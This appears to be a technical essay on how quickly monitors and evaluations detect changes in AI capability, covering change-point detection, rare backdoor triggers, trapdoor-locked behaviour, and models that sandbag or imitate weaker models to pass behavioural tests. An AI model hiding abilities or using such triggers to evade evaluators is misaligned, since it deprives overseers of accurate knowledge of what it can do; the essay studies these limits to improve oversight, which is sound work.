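Saving checkpoints more often does not solve this problem. If the gain doubles every 1,000 training steps, testing ten times as often with 1,000 questions each time is much like asking ten times as many questions at the original interval. Either change brings the alarm forward by about 1.7 doublings, or 1,700 steps. For this kind of growth, the lead time depends mainly on how quickly the gain doubles, and only weakly on the size of the test. A developer who needs three weeks to respond is unlikely to get enough warning if the gain doubles every two days, even with a very large benchmark.

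### When the monitor does not know what to expect

CUSUM needs the distributions before and after the change, f₀ and f₁, in advance. Tartakovsky and colleagues write that in practice f₀ is often known but f₁ rarely is. For a model in training, it is doubtful that even f₀ is known. Accuracy may already be rising, so the monitor has to compare each score with a forecast of ordinary progress. Lai's theory allows f₀ to vary over time but requires knowing how it varies. If the forecast is slightly too low at every checkpoint, CUSUM adds up the errors as if they were evidence of a jump.

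Not knowing the size of the change is an easier problem. The monitor can calculate the evidence for a change to each plausible new accuracy and use the largest figure. With this *generalised likelihood ratio*, random variation is more likely to look like a change, so the threshold has to rise. For changes at least as large as the step from 25% to 27%, in either direction, the threshold would rise from 6.9 to about 9.3, based on an inequality of Lorden's that Bartroff and Tartakovsky reproduce. The delay for that step would rise from 6.6 checkpoints to just under 9. They describe the inequality as usually too pessimistic, so the actual increase in delay should be smaller. As false alarms become very rare, the proportional increase in delay shrinks to zero.

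Ram and Ramdas assume much less, only that each observation lies in a fixed range and that its mean was at most some value m before the change. They replace D in the delay formula with the smallest divergence between the new distribution and any distribution that satisfies those two conditions. They prove that no procedure can do better than the resulting limit by Pollak's measure, and they construct one that reaches it.

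This works well for benchmark answers. If each answer scores 0 or 1 and m is 25%, the closest permitted distribution to 27% accuracy is 25% accuracy. The divergence per answer is the same as before, so to a first approximation the alarm takes no longer, even though the monitor uses so little information.

But the monitor has to use the individual answers. Suppose it receives only the average score from each checkpoint, which also lies between 0 and 1. Scores close to 27% at every checkpoint are strong evidence of a change because each one averages 1,000 independent answers. The monitor doesn't use that fact, so it can't rule out that the old model scored about 27% at 93% of checkpoints and zero at the rest, which gives a mean of 25%. By my calculation, the evidence per checkpoint falls from 1.05 nats to about 0.08, and the formula's delay rises from under seven checkpoints to about 90. The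 averages contain nearly all the evidence, but a monitor can use it only with the right assumptions about how the scores vary.

### A run that ends

A training run has a limited number of checkpoints, and a developer may care more about the chance of any false alarm during the run than about the mean time to one. If false alarms come at a roughly constant rate, a mean time of 1,000 checkpoints gives about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm in a run of 200. Reducing that chance to 5% requires a mean time of about 3,900 checkpoints, which increases the delay in detecting the step to 27% from 6.6 checkpoints to about 7.9.

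Lai proposed a related constraint, which limits the chance of a false alarm in any window of a given length. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) applies the limit to the whole run and replaces the average delay with a *latency*, a number of observations that the delay may reach or exceed only with a small chosen probability. A latency is closer to what a developer needs, because the average delay can be six checkpoints even when one jump in ten goes undetected for thirty.

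They prove that the latency must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the run's length. A constant threshold works if the developer knows that length and sets the threshold accordingly. If the run might continue indefinitely, any constant threshold will eventually produce a false alarm, so they use one that rises slowly with time. In one version with a 5% false-alarm limit, the threshold would be about 8.1 nats at checkpoint 10 and 12.7 at checkpoint 100. Not knowing when training will end therefore adds several checkpoints of delay in detecting a small change late in the run.

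Huang and Veeravalli also treat the case where the averages before and after the change are both unknown. Their monitor tries every way of splitting the scores so far into an earlier and a later part, and compares the two averages. It first needs some unchanged checkpoints to establish a baseline. If I apply their theorem to 1,000-question scores in a run of 200 checkpoints, with the same 5% limit, its guarantee for a two-point rise requires more than 260 unchanged checkpoints, which is more than the whole run contains. For a rise from 25% to 40%, ten unchanged checkpoints are enough, and the latency is then at most about ten more. The procedure may do much better than its guarantee, but the guarantee is useful here only for large changes.

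All these results assume that a change lasts, but an ability might appear at one checkpoint and be gone by the next. Moustakides notes that CUSUM is not necessarily optimal for changes that reverse. A Shewhart chart may be worth running alongside it, since Xie and colleagues report that it has the best chance of detecting a change at the moment it occurs.

### Fifty benchmarks

Developers usually run many benchmarks at once, and each can raise false alarms. If 50 benchmarks each have a false alarm every 1,000 checkpoints on average, and their false alarms are independent, one of them will raise a false alarm about every 20 checkpoints. To get back to one per 1,000 overall, each benchmark needs a mean time to false alarm of 50,000 checkpoints. This raises the delay in detecting a step to 27% on one benchmark from 6.6 checkpoints to 10.3, a modest increase for monitoring 50 abilities instead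 of one.

Averaging the benchmarks into a single score is much worse if only one of them has changed. Overall accuracy then rises from 25% to 25.04%, which provides about 0.02 nats per checkpoint even with all 50,000 questions, and the formula gives a delay of more than 300 checkpoints. But if all 50 benchmarks rise to 27% together, the combined score provides about 52 nats and the monitor detects the change at once. A developer who doesn't know whether a jump will be broad or narrow could run both kinds of monitor and divide the tolerance for false alarms between them. This adds little delay, because the delay depends on the logarithm of that tolerance.

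The developer would also like to know which ability has changed. Tartakovsky and colleagues describe a rule from Lai (2000) that raises an alarm only when the evidence for one explanation exceeds the evidence for every other by a set margin. This protects against naming the wrong ability, but it could delay the alarm considerably if two benchmarks test overlapping skills, because the evidence for both explanations would rise together.

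### Asking the same questions again

The calculations so far use fresh questions at every checkpoint, whereas most benchmarks reuse the same ones. Suppose a model that doesn't know the answers always chooses A, and A happens to be right for 264 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions. If the questions are reused, the model scores 264 every time, so a CUSUM monitor that expects 25% adds 0.42 nats at each checkpoint and raises a false alarm at the 17th. With fresh questions, a score of 264 would be an ordinary fluctuation that later scores would soon offset.

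It is a mistake to count the same chance result 17 times as if it were new evidence each time. Lai's extension to dependent observations avoids this by using the probability of each new result given all the earlier ones. If this model has already scored 264 several times, another 264 is expected and adds no evidence. If the evidence calculated this way still settles to a positive average per observation after a change, that average replaces D in the formula. CUSUM then reaches the limit as before, under some technical conditions.

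The calculation is harder, however, because the probability of each new result may depend on the entire history, so the simple update of W no longer works in general. Lai solved this by considering only change-points within a recent window. The monitor also needs a reasonable statistical model of how a question's earlier answers predict its next one. Reusing questions can then even help, because a question that the monitored AI has missed 20 times in a row and now answers correctly is more informative than a new question. Wang gained the same advantage by comparing training runs task by task.

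### Choosing what to ask

A monitor can also shorten the delay by asking more informative questions. A question on which the model's accuracy rises from 1% to 10% provides about 0.14 nats of evidence, so about 48 independent questions would reach the threshold of 6.9. If accuracy rose from 25% to 27%, it would take about 6,600. Questions that are hard to answer by guessing can therefore shorten the delay much more than multiple-choice questions, provided that the change affects them.

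Veeravalli, Fellouris and Moustakides (2023), in *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing*, study a monitor that chooses each query based on earlier results. The lower limit on its delay is log γ divided by the KL divergence of the most informative query. Which query is most informative depends on the kind of change, which isn't known in advance. Their procedure uses recent observations to estimate which change most likely occurred, then chooses the query that would provide the most evidence for it. Occasionally it chooses a query at random instead, in case the estimate is wrong. As false alarms become very rare, its delay approaches that of a monitor designed for the change that occurred.

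Suppose a tester has 20 benchmarks but can run only one at each checkpoint, and accuracy on one of them jumps from 25% to 27%. Running them in rotation provides an average of 0.05 nats per checkpoint, and the formula gives a delay of about 130 checkpoints. Running the changed benchmark every time would reduce the delay to 6.6 checkpoints. An adaptive tester's delay would fall somewhere in between, because running each benchmark once takes 20 checkpoints. The guarantee of Veeravalli and colleagues provides little information about a search this short.

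Their method also requires a finite list of possible changes, drawn up in advance, and the distribution of answers each change would produce for each query. A developer could write such a list for known risks, such as an improved ability to find software vulnerabilities, but it would not include an unfamiliar ability. Each change on the list must also alter the answers to at least one of the available queries, and finding inputs this sensitive for a language model is a research problem of its own.

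## Which changes does a test set miss entirely?

The delays calculated so far apply only if a change affects the model's answers to at least some of the monitor's test questions. If an ability shows only on other inputs, the monitor never detects it. If the relevant inputs are in the test but rare, most of the delay comes from waiting for one to come up.

### A trigger in one input per 100,000

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies models that behave differently when an input contains a *trigger*. On every other input, such a model answers exactly as an unchanged one would. A trigger can be something ordinary, such as snow in one of the preprint's examples. Snow is rare in a self-driving car's test data but present on nearly every trip for a customer in a snowy region. For a new capability, the trigger is whatever feature of a request calls for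 that capability.

Suppose the trigger appears in one of every 100,000 test questions. A tester who draws 10,000 questions at random has about a 9.5% chance of including at least one trigger. It takes 100,000 questions on average to draw the first trigger, and about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of drawing one. After 10,000 questions, the total variation distance between the records of the changed and unchanged models is at most 9.5%, so an alarm rule with a 5% chance of a false alarm on those questions will catch the change at most 14.5% of the time.

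If one question in 100,000 contains the trigger, a monitor that asks 1,000 fresh questions at each checkpoint would need 100 checkpoints on average to encounter it. If the monitor reuses the same 1,000 questions, there is a 99% chance that none of them contains the trigger, and then it never detects the change. Even when the trigger does come up, the monitor would have to check answers individually to notice the unusual one, because one changed answer in 100,000 moves the average score by at most a thousandth of a percentage point.

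If all 10,000 answers look normal, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that unusual answers come up less than about once per 3,300 questions. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that for much rarer events, the sample average is almost always zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Rare events can still matter in deployment because deployed models process billions of queries a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). Even if users' requests were just like the test questions, a one-in-100,000 trigger would come up about 10,000 times in every billion queries.

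Srivastava also asks how accurately a tester can estimate *deployment risk*, the model's average loss in real use, where each answer has a loss between 0 and 1. Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, δ the share of deployment inputs that contain it, L the difference the trigger makes to the average loss, and m the number of questions. If the tester samples at random from the test distribution, the average error in the worst case is at least

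(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

The proof compares an unchanged model with a changed one whose risk differs by δL. With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, no trigger comes up. The tester then has the same evidence about both models and no basis for giving them different estimates. Any single estimate must be wrong by at least δL/2 for one of them.

If every deployment input contains the trigger and L is 1, the bound for 10,000 questions is about 0.23. A tighter argument, not in the preprint, doubles this. When no trigger appears, the errors for the two models add up to at least 1, so the average error for one of them is at least half of 0.905, or about 0.45. A tester who asked nothing and always reported a risk of 0.5 would be wrong by 0.5, so the 10,000 questions are almost useless.

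In this example, the trigger is very rare in test inputs but present in every deployment input. If it were as rare in deployment as in the test, Srivastava's bound would fall to about two in a million.

### When the tester chooses the questions

Srivastava's second bound covers a tester who chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. To make searching useless, the proof scatters the trigger. A random function assigns each possible input a number between 0 and 1, and the inputs with numbers below ε are the triggers. Whatever new question the tester asks next, the chance of meeting a trigger is still ε. The average error in the worst case is then at least

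(εL/4)(1 − mε),

which is also about two millionths with the figures above.

The bound is tiny because the scattered trigger is, on average, just as rare in deployment as in testing. The added risk averages 0.00001, so a tester who ignored every answer and reported no added risk would be wrong by that much on average. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a tester who chooses questions can miss a large deployment risk. Srivastava says that a large gap between testing and deployment requires someone with privileged information.

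For that case, the preprint uses cryptography. A *trapdoor function* is easy to calculate forwards but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Suppose each input contains two numbers, and the model changes its behaviour when the function turns the second number into the first. Someone with the key can find a matching second number for any first number, so every deployment input can contain the trigger. A tester without the key would have to guess, and no feasible number of questions would be enough. The argument also fails if the tester can calculate the function forwards, because they could then pick any second number, work out the first, and give the model the pair.

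Someone would have to build such a lock deliberately. Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds concern worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. A capability that arises in ordinary training is probably easier to find, since a request for exploit code closely resembles other requests about code.

Searching works best when near misses look different from ordinary answers. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most severe responses, and generate variations whose responses are at least as severe. They then repeat the process, raising the severity threshold each time. With as few as 200 queries, the method elicited extreme behaviour, such as very long responses, in ten open-weight models and two frontier models. The search works because length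 comes in degrees, so a fairly long response helps to find a longer one, whereas a scattered trigger offers no such partial successes.

Jones and colleagues use a different graded signal, the probability that a query produces a harmful answer, which can be above zero even when the sampled answer is harmless. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so a small test can forecast the risk in a larger deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. But the method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and most of the experiments used token probabilities, which a black-box tester doesn't have. The method would also miss a trigger that has no effect unless it is fully present, because queries without the trigger would show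 no sign of it.

### How much do the internals add?

Srivastava presents access to a model's internals as a way past these limits. The white-box evaluator has a *probe*, a classifier that reads the model's internals and reports whether the trigger is present, with known error rates. The quality of the probe, γ, is its true-positive rate plus its true-negative rate, minus 1. A perfect probe has a γ of 1, and one that guesses has a γ of 0. To estimate the deployment risk to within r, with a chance of failure of at most η, the theorem asks for

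18 ln(12/η) / (γ²r²)

deployment inputs and the same number of test inputs. With a perfect probe, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that is about 9,900 of each.

But this evaluator also has deployment inputs, which the black-box evaluators did not have. Anyone with those inputs can run the model on them and average the losses. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one, shows that 185 deployment inputs are enough to guarantee the same accuracy without a probe. Both figures are sufficient sample sizes, so the probe method might need fewer inputs than its guarantee requires. Even so, the theorem gives no reason to credit the improvement to access to the model's internals.

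The proof also fails when the probe is imperfect. Suppose 10% of deployment inputs contain the trigger, the loss is 1 with the trigger and 0 without it, and the probe is right 90% of the time whether or not the trigger is present. The true risk is 0.1, but even with unlimited deployment samples, the preprint's corrected estimate converges to about 0.012.

A fairer comparison would give both evaluators the same inputs. A probe could then save effort when answers take a lot of work to judge, for example by picking out the few that a chemist needs to check. In the trapdoor case, a tester who found the function in the weights could compute it forwards to write triggers. The theorem covers neither advantage. If the tester has only the original test inputs, a probe that works only if the input contains the trigger will have no more chances to detect it than a black-box tester does.

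Deployment inputs are also available without access to internals. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes an OpenAI method in which researchers take the beginnings of de-identified conversations from a recent deployment and have the new model write the next reply. In tests with GPT-5 models, the method predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

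The method still has trouble with rare events, as Eshra and colleagues note, and past conversations may not resemble future ones. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.05, the estimated risk can be off by up to 0.05 for that reason alone. The mismatch could be large for new capabilities, because people rarely keep asking a model for something it can't do. Requests that would reveal a new ability are therefore probably rarer in old conversations than they will be once users discover it.

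### Why failing a test does not show that an ability is absent

A tester can ask the right question and still learn little from a wrong answer, because a model that lacks an ability may answer like one that has it but doesn't use it. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, develops a theory of this asymmetry. The theory describes each agent, whether a model or its evaluator, by a *partition*, which divides the possible inputs into groups of inputs that the agent cannot tell apart internally, so the agent must give the same reply to every input in a group.

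Mahran's worked example has 20 solutions, one with valid reasoning and one with flawed reasoning for each final answer from 0 to 9. The judge reads only the final answer. It sends a solution to an examinee, which passes if it returns a solution with the same final answer. One examinee also reads the reasoning, but always returns the valid solution with that answer. Another reads only the final answer and gives the same replies. Both pass every time, so the judge cannot tell which of them recognises flawed reasoning. A third examinee misreads 8 as 3, so it gives the same reply for both answers and fails on at least one.

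Mahran proves a general version of each result. A model that draws every distinction its evaluator draws can reproduce the behaviour of any agent that relies only on those distinctions. But if a model cannot tell two inputs apart, and no single reply is acceptable for both, it will fail on at least one of them when the tester tries both. Passing can therefore show that a model draws a distinction. To conclude from a failure that it doesn't, the tester must also assume that the model would have passed if it could.

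If the judge also reads the reasoning, the first examinee can prove that it recognises flawed solutions. But if it keeps returning valid ones, it fails on exactly the same inputs as the examinee that ignores the reasoning. More generally, a model that can draw every distinction another agent draws can copy that agent's behaviour exactly. If it does, no behavioural test can tell the two apart.

These theorems concern an idealised agent that has no memory between questions and always gives the same answer to the same question. If its answers are random instead, it has at most a one-in-four chance of passing on both of two inputs that it cannot tell apart. The theory proves only that suitable replies exist. A real model would also have to know how its target behaves and be able to compute the replies. The tester is guaranteed to catch a shortfall only by trying every input, and Mahran does not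 estimate how many questions would be enough in practice. A rare trigger is therefore as much of a problem here as for Srivastava's tester.

Drawing a distinction also takes much less than having an ability. Mahran counts copying as drawing a distinction, so a language model that can repeat its prompt word for word already distinguishes every input. Such a model has almost no shortfalls of the kind the theorem can catch, even if it is bad at the task. The result about imitation is more useful for judging claims about capability.

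Mahran concludes that a developer who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model cooperated. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that such claims also assume that evaluators thought of all the relevant dangers, that they brought out the model's full abilities, and that a model that fails the test task cannot do the dangerous task it stands for. A claim that a model has an ability needs much weaker assumptions, since a model that writes a working exploit can evidently write one. Tests therefore put a lower bound on capability.

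A failed test is still evidence that a model lacks an ability. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability, and that a model with the ability would fail the test 5% of the time. After a failure, the chance that the model has it falls to just under 5%. But the 5% failure rate depends on assumptions about how well the tester elicits the ability and whether the model cooperates, and the failed test cannot confirm them.

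### Recovering abilities that a model does not show

Testers can also fine-tune a model, which changes it, so even a model that perfectly imitates a weaker one may stop doing so. With the password-locked models described earlier, fine-tuning on a few demonstrations was often enough to bring out the hidden abilities. Mahran cites work by Hofstätter and colleagues in which prompting alone brought out hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, although on a coding task one type of model responded only to fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues, whom Mahran also cites, added random noise to models' weights. Noise normally lowers scores, but when the models were instructed to underperform, it raised their scores significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark.

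*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested several such methods on sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on some tests, and a second team tried to identify those two. The second team classified one of the five models correctly using transcripts, prompting and probes, and two once the rules allowed fine-tuning, which is still worse than chance. Yet fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in every underperforming model.

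Detection remained difficult partly because the same fine-tuning sometimes improved the honest models too. Those gains are still informative for someone who wants to know what a model can do. If one example raises a model's score substantially, the original score understated what the model could easily be made to do, whether or not it was hiding anything.

Taylor and colleagues caution that underperformance that a team has trained into a model may be easier to undo than underperformance that comes from the model's own goals. Their underperforming models also all shared one base model, Llama 3.3 70B. Fine-tuning on tasks where the models were not underperforming did not restore their performance on the tasks where they were, so a team cannot rely on fine-tuning to reveal an ability that nobody has thought to test.

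How much elicitation is enough depends on the danger. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart suggest that evaluators might justify a claim to have done enough by having better access to the model than any malicious user. For example, they could fine-tune the model and test a version without safety training, while the public gets only a monitored interface. For harm that a model might cause on its own initiative, there is no malicious user to compare with, so evaluators would need to come close to the limit of what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart think it is unclear how evaluators could currently justify assuming they had done so.

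## How late do benchmark curves reveal an acceleration?

People outside an AI company rarely see its checkpoints, only the models it releases, and only a model that beats all earlier ones shows how fast the best models are improving. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, counts 17 such models between December 2021 and December 2025, or about one every three months. The count is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks. Epoch AI uses that many partly because, according to its *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

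A single release can reveal a large jump in ability. An acceleration, meaning a lasting rise in the rate of improvement, takes longer to establish because analysts need several releases to estimate a rate.

### Floors and ceilings

Most benchmarks respond to progress only within a limited range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes this with an S-shaped curve. A model with capability C that takes a benchmark of difficulty D scores

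σ(α(C − D)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

When C equals D, the score is 50%. The slope α sets how quickly the score rises with capability. Benchmarks with steep curves saturate quickly, while those with shallow curves can distinguish models over a wider range of capability.

The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. On a benchmark with an illustrative slope of 5, a model line that starts at 1% and improves at this rate would score 14% after one year, 71% after two and 97% after three. Capability rises steadily, but the score rises fastest in the second year and levels off in the third.

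Suppose the pace of progress doubles. The table shows the score on the same benchmark three months later, for different starting scores. The last column gives the KL divergence between the two outcomes.

| Score at the change | Three months later, old pace | Three months later, double pace | Evidence per question (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 3.8% | 0.007 |
| 50% | 66.5% | 79.8% | 0.043 |
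| 97.5% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 0.002 |

A question in the middle of the range provides about six times as much evidence of the doubling as one near the floor, and over 20 times as much as one near the ceiling. Guessing raises the floor on a multiple-choice test, and errors in the answer key can lower the ceiling by keeping even a perfect model below 100%.

When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. The foundation reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in early September. Gains in the best score therefore accelerated sharply, from 30 points in about four months to 32 points in six weeks. If the scores follow the S-shaped curve above, however, the underlying pace hardly changed, because α(C − D) rose by roughly one unit a month in both periods. It is uncertain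 whether ARC-AGI-3 follows that curve. Scores also depend on the testing set-up. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with different software around it, including context-management features that OpenAI had designed, and this difference is larger than the gain since July.

### Detecting a doubling in simulated data

An index that combines benchmarks can keep measuring progress after any one of them saturates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits the curve above to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, estimating every C, D and α together. It then uses synthetic data to test how soon such an index would reveal an acceleration.

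One example simulation has 30 benchmarks and 600 models released at random times between 2020 and 2030. Capability rises linearly until the start of 2027, then rises faster by a chosen factor. Benchmark difficulty rises linearly throughout, with some random noise. The simulation tests each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discards scores below 5% or above 95%.

The detector receives only the remaining scores. It estimates each model's capability, focuses on the frontier models, and fits two straight lines that meet at whichever date gives the best fit. It reports an acceleration if the second slope is more than a set multiple of the first.

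With moderate noise and every model speeding up, it detected a doubling within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on this delay. Raising noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration hardly mattered, which is surprising because change-point detection theory predicts that larger changes are much quicker to find.

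False alarms may be part of the explanation. On synthetic data with no acceleration, the detector still reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. A rule that triggers this easily may go off soon after a break, whatever its size. An alarm is also fairly weak evidence. If an analyst initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the pace has doubled, an alarm raises that to only about 40%, even if the detector never misses a real doubling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* accordingly recommends the method for flagging possible accelerations for further investigation.

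Two to three months is probably optimistic for real releases. In the simulation, scores are available as soon as a model appears and the pace changes abruptly on one date, though *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous. The exact settings behind the result are also unclear, because the main text describes accelerations of two, four and eight times, while the appendix lists 2.5 and five.

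### The acceleration of 2024

On real scores, the same detector finds a break in April 2024, when the slope rises from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio is 1.95, just below the paper's threshold of 2, so the detector raises no alarm, even with more than a year of data after the break. A threshold of 2 is a poor choice for detecting a doubling, because an unbiased estimate of an exact doubling would fall below it about half the time.

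Epoch AI dates the break to April 2024 but first reported it about 20 months later, in December 2025. Its web page has no date, but the data include a model released on 17 December, and AIgazine's *AI Capability Scores Jump 89% Faster Since April 2024* covered the finding by 25 December. An earlier sign came from a different measure, the *task horizon*, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. In March 2025, researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published evidence that task horizons had begun in 2024 to double every four months instead of every seven.

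Some of those 20 months went into building the index, which did not exist in April 2024, so the gap overstates the statistical delay. But an analyst who had the index at the time would still have struggled to detect the acceleration. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it. At those rates, the two trends differ by only 1.8 points three months after the break, while the uncertainty interval for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was nearly 13 points wide. Only six of the 17 record-setting models came before the break, and three of those date from the winter of 2021–22.

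Even with data up to December 2025, the date and size of the acceleration are uncertain. The data favour two lines over one by a Bayes factor of 5.7. The 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 times for the increase in pace and March 2023 to 19 August 2024 for the date. The date interval ends before the September 2024 release of o1-preview, an early *reasoning model* (one that works through a problem at length before answering), though Epoch AI links the acceleration to such models. The two fitted lines have to meet, so they can't represent a sudden step, and a step in September could have pulled the estimated break earlier.

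Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested this more carefully by comparing how well eight kinds of curve predicted later results on four measures. On three measures, the best predictions came from fitting reasoning models separately, with a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the report could not establish a precise growth rate.

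The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming. Two years after the estimated break, there was strong evidence of an acceleration in those fields, but its size and breadth were still unclear.

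Access to unreleased models may reveal an acceleration sooner. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR's estimate of the benchmark trend was higher than Anthropic's published estimate, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models. METR also said that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

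### Eight months, then 4.7

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has repeatedly had to revise its estimate of how fast AI cyber capabilities are improving. It tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that by February 2026 the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

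The revision makes a large difference to forecasts. A task length that doubles every eight months grows 2.8-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows 5.9-fold. The February estimate covers the whole period since late 2024, so if it is right, task lengths had already been doubling every 4.7 months for about a year when AISI put the figure at eight months.

The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. Other measurements give broadly similar rates. AISI calculates 4.2 months from METR's software tasks, and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports Lyptus Research's estimate of 5.7 months for cyber tasks since 2024. These estimates support one another, but less strongly than independent samples would, because they rely on similar methods and many of the same models.

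AISI could recognise the jump in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as soon as it tested them, but it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Some gains also came without a new model name. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, succeeding on the harder one in three of ten attempts.

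### At the limit of the test

By then AISI was also running out of hard enough tasks. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, which understates their abilities. Without that limit, the models fail too rarely for AISI to calculate a task horizon, the task length at which success falls to 80%.

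METR's estimates become more uncertain as models approach the limit. In the data Epoch AI published with its analysis of the 2024 break, GPT-4 has a 50% task horizon of 5.4 minutes, with an interval of 2.5 to 9.7 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 has an estimated horizon of 4.8 hours, with an interval of 1.8 to over 20 hours. Globaia reports that the longest horizon had reached roughly 17 hours by April 2026, but METR regards measurements above 16 hours as less reliable.

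Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours and horizons are doubling every 4.2 months. After another 4.2 months, the best model would reach 32 hours at the old pace, or 64 hours if the pace had doubled. Either model might get a nearly perfect score on a test without tasks that long, so the results would provide almost no evidence of the acceleration.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this problem for a threshold that evaluators want to detect. They rank dangers on a scale from 0 to 10 and assign the tests a sensitivity r(y) at each level y. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test detects. If the model's true level is Y and the threshold is y*, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing is

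exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y* to Y.

Only tests with a difficulty between the threshold and the model's true level can show that the model has crossed the threshold. A model that passes an easier test may still be below the threshold, and the theory assumes that a model fails every test above its own level.

In one illustration, the threshold is 5 and the danger rises by one level per time step. A good set of tests, with a sensitivity of 2 per level, detects the crossing after an average of 0.5 steps. A set with a sensitivity of 0.5 per level misses the crossing nearly 10% of the time, and takes an average of 1.5 steps when it does detect it.

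Bova and colleagues then reduce the sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if evaluators had not yet built tests for the most severe dangers. The weaker set of tests now misses the crossing 40% of the time. The sensitivity integrates to 0.5 between levels 5 and 6 and 0.4 between levels 6 and 10, for a total of 0.9, and e⁻⁰·⁹ is about 0.41. The average lag falls to 1.27 steps only because it excludes undetected crossings, many of which the tests would previously have detected late.

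If the threshold lies well above level 6, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. With no tests above the threshold, the integral is zero and the evaluator never detects the crossing. If the tests have a gap just above the threshold, the evaluator can detect the crossing only once the model reaches the next level they cover.

In this model, the tests' sensitivity determines how far past the threshold a system gets before they detect it. If capabilities advance twice as fast, the alert comes in half the time, but the system is just as dangerous by then. Concentrating all the tests on severe dangers is also risky, because evaluators can't see a system approaching the threshold. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for higher levels.

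The model uses invented numbers and assumes that dangers fall on a single scale and that tests never raise false alarms. Bova and colleagues say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and they found it hard to infer how sensitive real tests are. But the result about missing tests doesn't depend on the particular numbers.

### Is there a natural unit of progress?

Estimating acceleration from benchmark scores assumes that equal gains in score represent equal amounts of progress. There is little reason to believe this, because scores depend on which questions the designer chose. Ten points near the bottom of the scale may represent much more or less progress than ten near the top. If a fifth of the questions depend on one technique, a model that learns it could gain 20 points at once. The jump would be smaller if the benchmark included fewer of those questions.

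A measure with a familiar unit, such as the time people take to complete a task, avoids part of this problem, but someone still has to choose between counting hours and counting doublings. A task horizon that doubles every six months is accelerating when measured in hours gained but steady when measured in doublings. Epoch AI uses the logarithm of the horizon, so it counts doublings.

A sufficiently abrupt kink in capability would still appear if the benchmark's scale changed. If the score is a smooth function g of capability C, the score's rate of change is g′(C) times the rate at which C is changing. Since g′(C) is the same just before and just after a kink, the score's rate of change jumps by the same factor as capability's. Stretching the scale can, however, create or remove a gradual bend. With one record-setting model every three months, analysts can seldom distinguish a kink from a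 bend, so the objection about scale is serious for the 2024 break.

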